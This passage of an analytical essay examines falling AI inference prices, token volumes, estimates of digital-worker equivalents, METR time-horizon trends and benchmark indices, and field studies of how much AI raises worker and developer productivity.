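In logs, Roodman's rate is five times Zhu's. Much of the gap could arise even with perfect data, because one study tracks the lowest price of reaching a fixed score and the other tracks prices across the whole market. If ten equally capable models each cost $10 and one drops to $1, the lowest price falls 90%, but the average log price falls by only about 0.23, equivalent to a 21% drop in price.

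In one of Zhu's extra calculations, the lowest price per token for models in the top quarter of capability as of January 2025 fell at a log rate of 0.84 a year. This approach is closer to Roodman's, but the rate is still only a third of Roodman's, so looking at the cheapest models does not explain the whole gap between the two estimates. Part of the remainder could come from the number of tokens per answer, which Roodman counts and a per-token price leaves out.

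The other calculation covers 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. In 2025 their quality-adjusted price fell at a log rate of 1.94 when every model counted equally, and 3.07, or about 21-fold a year, when Zhu weighted the models by their share of tokens. The sample is small and comes from a marketplace where switching is easy, but it suggests that an index that counts every listing equally can badly understate the fall in the prices people actually pay.

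Zhu's per-task series include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score, so they cannot be used to test Roodman's result. Roodman's result does not refute Zhu's either, because the lowest prices can collapse while prices in the middle of the market change slowly. Roodman's figure is more relevant to a firm that has a fixed task and will switch to whichever model does it most cheaply. A firm that stayed with one model throughout would have seen its price barely change.

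Whether machine thinking has left the older trend depends heavily on this choice. Zhu's central rate of 0.51 is almost the same as Nordhaus's 0.53 for computing, which would make AI a continuation of seventy years of falling computing costs. But Nordhaus counted a doubling of speed as a doubling of computing, while Zhu values extra capability at its market price. When sellers offer much better models for little more money, that price is small, even if the improvement is worth a lot to buyers. Zhu notes that the true cost of living may therefore have fallen by more than a hedonic index does. The case for a break is good for work that AI could already do a year or two ago, but for the average model on sale, the evidence so far fits the old trend about as well.

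### Counting tokens

Lower prices make more machine thinking affordable, and its volume has grown quickly. Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025. By May 2026 it was processing 1.2 billion a second, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), or about 3.2 quadrillion a month, nearly seven times as many. The monthly total doubled to 980 trillion by July 2025, then grew more slowly, by about 3.3-fold in ten months, or roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI puts growth at around tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, which is more than these figures imply for Google.

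Token counts are a poor measure of useful work, partly because most tokens are input to a model rather than output. Epoch AI gives the example of a typical request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At that ratio, Google's models would generate only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens they process each second. Many of those would go into the summaries that appear above search results, whether or not anyone reads them.

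Agents make the problem worse. At every step, an agent rereads the whole record, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier messages. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and writes 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. It writes 50,000 tokens but reads about 1.7 million, so reading makes up 97% of its token count, and nearly all of that is text it has seen before. Providers make rereading cheap by storing intermediate results in memory, but the reread tokens still count toward the total.

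*AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter use 7.3 trillion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for people, and that agents are mostly rereading. Much of the recent boom in tokens may therefore reflect a change in how software uses models, and finished work may have risen much less.

Greater efficiency can also lower the token count without reducing the work done. For example, a model might solve a problem in 500 tokens instead of 10,000.

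A better way to measure volume when quality changes is to divide spending by a quality-adjusted price, as statisticians do. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that revenue at the leading model developers has recently grown about fivefold a year. That implies about eight times as much machine thinking each year using Zhu's price index, or 65 times as much using Roodman's. The 65-fold figure is surely too high as an estimate of useful work, because customers spend much of their money on the newest models, while Roodman's rate of price decline applies to performance levels that models have already reached. Even eightfold annual growth is far above anything in the history of computing or electricity.

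### From tokens to digital workers

Token counts are easier to picture when converted into numbers of people. Soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, Epoch AI tried to do this for OpenAI by estimating how many workers' worth of thinking the company could supply on tasks its models can do.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, for running models. Together they could do around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. If GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, at perhaps 4,000 tokens each, and adding a quarter for API customers gives 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

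Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens make up a person's working day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from the evaluation group METR. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. By that measure, OpenAI could supply between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

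Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another common method, which divides a company's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

Meta's token use shows how much estimates of AI labor depend on the rate used to convert tokens into human work. Epoch AI reports that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Assuming 25 input tokens for every output token, that is about a million output tokens per employee per day. At the human rate of thinking, this is equivalent to four extra full-time colleagues for each employee. At the rate from the METR tasks, it is equivalent to between an eighth of a colleague and one and a quarter. The METR rate seems much more plausible, because a fivefold rise in output per employee would be hard to miss, but it still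 assumes that the tokens went into work as useful as METR's tasks.

The wage comparison in the same exercise is less speculative. Epoch AI estimates that an hour-long debugging task costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 can do it. Using GPT-5 would still save money after a good deal of checking by an engineer, though if the AI costs $10 and the engineer $50 an hour, the saving disappears once checking reaches 48 minutes.

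### Agents on the chips of 2027

Li and Bye describe a later estimate that starts from hardware instead of tokens. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and scarce, so projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027 limit how many chips manufacturers can build. Multiplying the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once gives the total number of agents. An agent here is one session of a model that keeps running, as in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

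Stewart reports that, by this method, the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each agent that runs nonstop counts as 4.2 employees. The agents would then equal 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

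These are estimates of capacity on chips that companies will ship through 2027, many of which do not exist yet. Delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle. The estimates also cannot be compared with the 7 million digital workers of 2025 to calculate a growth rate, because the 2025 figure is for one company and is based on tokens, while these estimates are for the whole world and are based on sessions.

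Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a more consistent measure of growth. It finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, the capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months.

Agent capacity can outgrow computing power because running an agent depends heavily on memory. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle for much of that time. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of arithmetic speed. Both have improved a lot in newer chips.

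AI chips can generate far fewer tokens when each request includes more input. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Long-running agents, whose work looks most like a person's job, are close to the second case, so about one-fortieth as many tokens are available for that work.

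It is uncertain whether customers will use all this capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of capacity, because demand was growing around tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. A shortage would keep the best models expensive, which would fit the pause in Zhu's index in the first half of 2026. However, one flat half-year is weak evidence of a shortage.

By October, Li and Bye were also considering a glut. If a fifth of the new chips served paying customers at current API prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Fivefold revenue growth would bring them to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Falling prices could close that gap without leaving any chips idle. In that case, a glut would give customers the same number of agent-hours for less money, at investors' expense.

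### What a worker-equivalent leaves out

Both conversions count only work that AI can already do. Seven million digital workers who can debug programs cannot do a plumber's work, and many office jobs include tasks that current models fail at no matter how many tokens they use. Adding chips raises the number of worker equivalents without expanding the range of tasks they can do.

An hour of AI work also differs from an hour of human work. An agent that needs an answer from its manager at three in the morning will do nothing useful until someone wakes up. A million copies of one model share the same blind spots, so giving them all the same problem adds much less than a million independent attempts would. But agents often work faster than people, and they can do some things no person could. For that reason, Epoch AI thinks its figure could serve as a lower bound on AI's economic effect once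 models can do most tasks. That seems premature while the main uncertainty is how many tasks models can finish unaided.

Supervision may be the most important omission. If a person had to spend an hour giving instructions and checking results for every 20 hours of agent work, the 140 million full-time equivalents at the bottom of the range would need 7 million full-time supervisors. The 720 million at the top would need 36 million, more than a third of all American knowledge workers. With an hour of supervision for every 200 hours of work, the top figure would fall to 3.6 million. The size of the usable workforce therefore depends less on the number of chips than on how long an agent can work before a person has to step in.

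## Which tasks AI can finish, and whether progress has sped up

The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, comes closest to showing how long an AI agent can work before a person has to step in. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By this measure, progress sped up around 2024, and an index that combines dozens of benchmarks shows a similar change. Both mostly cover work that a computer can grade, and AI companies have concentrated their training on the same kind of work.

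### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do each task as fast as they can, generally from the same instructions the AI gets. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI agent try every task six times and scores the results with software.

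The last step is to fit a curve for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the model's log odds of success fall when the task length doubles. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). In METR's results, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

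A model with an even chance of success overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not agents, which are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire. An engineer who already knows the project might need much less time.

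### From one hour to 27

METR's first paper, in March 2025, estimated the best models' time horizon at about an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the doubling rates in between, for a set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1.

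| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 2019–25 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time seems to have shortened gradually. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the rate since 2023. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that interval, so it is only weak evidence of a second acceleration.

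The gain is small when measured in years of earlier progress, the unit AI Impacts uses for discontinuities. Going from one hour to 27 hours requires 4.75 doublings, which would have taken 33 months at the original pace but took about 20. AI therefore gained roughly a year, far short of the ten years that count as a substantial jump.

### What new tasks do to the comparison

That calculation assumes that an hour on the old tasks is equivalent to an hour on the new ones, which is doubtful. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and they became too easy for newer models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the set had 19 tasks longer than eight hours when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably, which gave a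 horizon of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, they will make current models look worse. There is weak evidence of this in the rise from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the 3.6 months METR reports. But growth that sped up during the period would also produce this gap.

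Cotra's forecasts show how hard this makes it to score predictions. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra raised that to over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks already in METR's set. A reading of 27 hours seems to support the January forecast, but it could also be compatible with the March one because the tasks changed.

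Errors in the human completion times affect estimates of models' time horizons more than estimates of how fast those horizons grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected because doubling every human time would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

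A bias that grows with task length would be worse. If the people METR recruited for the hardest tasks were unusually good, their times would be too short relative to those for the easier tasks, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had no valid human times, so METR used an expert's estimate. Cotra notes that this happened more often with long tasks.

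### How much is a doubling worth?

A tenfold rise in the horizon is not always the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes a person. Among tasks that take a person between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

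This casts some doubt on the speed-up of 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes in early 2023 and the best models reached an hour two years later, so the frontier crossed the easy stretch during those years. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth from 2025 on, when the horizon kept doubling at least as fast even though models had reached the part of the scale where difficulty rises steadily with length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

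*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple account of how the task horizon could grow exponentially. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it can complete half the time therefore has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year.

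The same progress can look small in one of the two units and large in the other. If accuracy per step rises by half a percentage point, from 99% to 99.5%, the chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to 61%. The simple model is only approximate. It implies that the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, but for GPT-5 the ratio was five and a half.

Horizons can also mislead when success barely depends on task length. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had workers rate AI output on tasks from across the labour market, and found that the feasible task length doubled about every 2.7 months. But the paper cautions against relying on that figure. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, a rise from 50% to 55% success lengthens the horizon by 28%. On a curve about a sixth as steep, the same rise would quadruple it. The paper therefore favours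 tracking the success rate at a given length, which also rose quickly.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because at first every model fails and soon afterwards every model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join them into one long series. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The equation is:

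score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark change with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, models with capabilities of 2, 2.5 and 3 score 50%, 82% and 95%. The first half-unit increase in capability adds 32 points and the second adds 13, so progress in raw scores can slow even when progress in capability doesn't. Scores from models tested on several benchmarks put the easy and hard ones on the same scale. The data cover 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, and zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense.

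GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Frontier models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year, but a straight line may not describe the trend best. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one change in slope, the change fell in April 2024, and the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

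The false alarm rate matters more than the threshold. Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it still detected one 38% of the time on average and up to 54% in some conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for a closer look. On its own, the 2024 bend would be weak evidence of an acceleration.

It does agree well with METR's series. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicts its time horizon fairly closely:

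horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, the horizon doubled every 6.4 months before the bend and every 3.3 months after it. METR's figures are seven months for the early years and 3.6 months in its latest update. The early figures agree partly because the researchers fitted the formula to METR's data. The match between the recent figures is more informative because METR published its update about a year later.

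Scores from the autumn of 2026 suggest the faster pace has continued. On the public index, which uses a different scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra's score is a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in about 13 months. If the 130 is for the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, the slope before the bend would have produced about 9 points in that time and the slope after it about 18. If it is for the October version, 16 points is about midway between the gains the two slopes would have produced. Neither reading shows another doubling of the pace.

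### Did reasoning models cause a jump or a steeper trend?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Developers train these models to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. If reasoning models brought a one-off jump, progress should have returned to its old rate afterwards. If they made the trend steeper, progress would move further above the old trend every year.

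Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to four measures of AI capability. It fits each curve to the early data and checks how well it predicts the next six months. On three of the measures (the capabilities index, METR's horizons on a log scale, and a mathematics index), the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Progress therefore seems to have sped up with reasoning models, though several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

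The timing is slightly off, since Ho and colleagues put the bend in the trend five months before o1-preview. That gap may be an artefact, because if the two fitted lines have to meet, a sudden jump in the data makes the estimated bend earlier.

It is harder to say what about these models made the difference, because companies began training models more heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for right answers) at about the same time as they began letting models use more computing power on each question.

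The fourth series, WeirdML, did not speed up. It gives a model unusual machine-learning problems, five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for these conditions, but also notes that the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect much.

Later evidence favours a steeper trend. The effect of a single jump should have worn off more than two years after o1-preview, yet METR's horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. There may also have been a second jump in 2026. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of capability scores for Anthropic's models and found a good fit with a jump at the Mythos family followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, though this fit is based on a small number of models from one company. In its own assessment, METR argues against a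 jump alone.

### The plateau that did not arrive

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, is 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The fit therefore gives a testable prediction that the ceiling is between three and four hours.

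Models passed the ceiling almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, whose results METR published in December 2025, reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The change in tasks between versions is far too small to explain the gap.

The sigmoid appeared to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. A 10% miss on a model with a three-hour horizon therefore counted thousands of times more than a 10% miss on one with a two-minute horizon, so the result depended on a handful of models from 2025. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which treats equal percentage errors alike. METR also points out that the first half of a sigmoid looks exponential, so tiny differences in early data lead to very different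 estimates of the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies a sigmoid for basic ability by a sigmoid for reasoning. In this model, basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The model remains barely plausible. METR's November figures show no slowdown, but METR changed its tasks in the same months, and such a recent slowdown would be hard to detect anyway.

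They presented this as a warning about fragile forecasts and accepted that exponential growth might continue. Their more durable argument is that a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, together look like a smooth exponential. As with the dynamo, the trend would then depend on a supply of new improvements, and the curve doesn't show when that supply will run out.

### Work that no program can mark

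METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving. On evaluation design, METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

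Results are similar for ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

AI is worse at messy work, but what matters for the trend is whether it is improving there just as fast. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, though at very different levels. Naam (2026) disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derives from Epoch AI's index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured for the same models on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

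A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, so at METR's latest pace real work would trail the benchmarks by only a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmarks implied. A widening gap would mean that the acceleration is largely confined to work with clear answers. However, four months is a short period, and the benchmark figures are converted from index scores, where METR's own measurements are least reliable. The internal work may also include requests that no one could have fulfilled, an objection that Naam's article addresses.

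Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon, even on clean tasks. If GPT-5's success curve kept its shape up to 99%, its horizon at that success rate would be about half a minute, compared with more than two hours at 50%. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks would heavily affect the results. It expects them to grow at a rate similar to the 50% horizon's, as the 80% horizon has. If they do, and the latest pace continues, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two and a half years after the 50% horizon did.

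GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of retries would have raised the share it completed much above two thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

METR's software also scores the answers with almost no human effort, and most employers have no such program. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and a person checks the result and redoes the whole task if it is wrong. If checking takes two hours, the person spends six hours on average and saves two. If it takes four hours, the person saves no time on average. The agent saves time only if checking takes less than the chance of success multiplied by the time the task would take a person. This condition is easy to meet with good automated tests but much harder for a research plan.

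## How much more workers produce when they use AI

Researchers measure what AI adds to a person's output by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Unlike tests of an agent working alone, these comparisons include a person who sets the task, corrects the draft or waits for the result. The results range from a 16% loss in output per hour to a gain of more than 100%, partly because the studies covered very different people and tasks.

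Some studies report time saved on each task, while others report extra output. Cutting the time per task by a share s raises output per hour by s ÷ (1 − s), so a 20% time saving adds 25% to output and a 50% saving doubles it.

### Chatbots and autocomplete

In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang tested ChatGPT on writing tasks typical of marketing and human resources. ChatGPT cut the time these tasks took by 37%, according to *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). Workers with the chatbot took about three minutes to get a draft and another 14 to edit it, so the 37% saving already accounts for the time spent checking and correcting the text.

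Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents who used a chat assistant based on GPT. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that these agents' productivity rose 14–15% on average and 34% among novices.

The most famous early figure comes from programming. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this figure came from 95 developers doing a single exercise.

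Cui and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), output rose by 26% on average, mostly among junior staff, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The earlier figure of 55.8% is time saved, which is equivalent to 126% more output, so the gain fell from 126% to 26%. *Vibe Coding* describes the 26% as roughly half the earlier figure, which overlooks the difference in units.

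### Experienced developers

METR's trial in early 2025 tested the people least likely to benefit from AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

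Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of developers reported higher productivity. The number of characters typed, recorded in the study's logs, also rose much faster for AI users than for non-users, but typing more isn't the same as finishing more work.

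METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks in case the experiment made them do them without AI. If AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's work and saves nothing on the rest, the true saving is 25%. But if the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no saving.

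METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not tell how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up and that its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) finds speedups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer, compared with 6% overall.

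The table puts the results in one unit, roughly in order of the tools people used.

| Study | Tool | Workers | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT | Professionals doing writing tasks | +59% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-based assistant | Customer-support agents | +14–15% |
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete | 95 developers, one exercise | +126% |
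| Cui and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete | 4,867 developers at work | +26% |
| METR, early 2025 | Cursor with Claude 3.5/3.7 | 16 experienced developers | −16% (−28% to −2%) |
| METR, from August 2025 | Mostly newer agents | 10 of the same developers | +22% (−8% to +61%) |
| METR, from August 2025 | Mostly newer agents | 47 other developers | +4% (−8% to +18%) |

Gains don't rise steadily down the table, but the workers and tasks change in almost every row, so this pattern is weak evidence of whether better models help more. The ten developers who took part twice come closest to a fair comparison. Their results improved a lot, though METR's selection problems affect them too.

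### Do better models help people more?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators AI models trained with different amounts of computing power. Translators worked 12.3% faster when their model had been trained with ten times as much computing power. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

A second trial, reported in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Access to any of 13 models raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. Each extra year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, which adds about 9% to output per hour. That would be unusually fast growth for a whole economy, but it is much slower than the growth in METR's time horizon, which had increased nearly sevenfold a year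 since 2023.

Merali concludes that one reason for the difference is that users stop once their work meets a fixed standard, even if the model could do much better. Newer models did better work than older ones when they ran alone, but people using them did not hand in better work than people using older ones.

Participants in the trial used a chatbot with few tools, which may explain why they showed no clear gain on tasks that involved several programs. The trial therefore provides little evidence about agents.

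*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that most field experiments compare having AI with not having it, so they can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of any model. The best evidence against the claim in its title comes from a study of programmers on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers keep their code.

### More code, slightly more software

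*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools: first autocomplete, then agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and most recently agents that work through an assigned task alone.

The researchers paired each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers in the same week could have been misleading, because many of those developers were probably using AI privately. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request asks colleagues to accept changes into a project, and a release is a finished version for users.

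| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – |

The columns add up to about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, which is the paper's main result. Some of the drop between the top and bottom rows may be because agents often write more lines of code than a person would for the same job.

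The 180% also overstates the rise in total work. It averages each developer's percentage change, so an occasional programmer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a full-time professional. The most active quarter of developers gained 21%, 62% and 7% from the three generations. Weighting the four activity groups by their earlier output gives a combined gain of about 100%.

People also tend to adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found 23% more commits. Subtracting that from autocomplete's 36% leaves 13%, almost the same as the 13.6% rise in commits in Cui's randomised trial. This may subtract too much, because Docker itself could make developers more productive. The effect of agents is still large after the same subtraction.

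Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a much smaller increase. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python and compared each developer's output across quarters. Using AI to write 30% of functions was associated with only 2.4% more commits. The classifier's mistakes probably make this estimate too low, and the data end in 2024, before most developers had coding agents.

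The GitHub data also suggest that better models bring larger gains. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain shrank and then levelled off under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose model did not change in 2022, showed no such rise, so practice alone seems unlikely to explain it.

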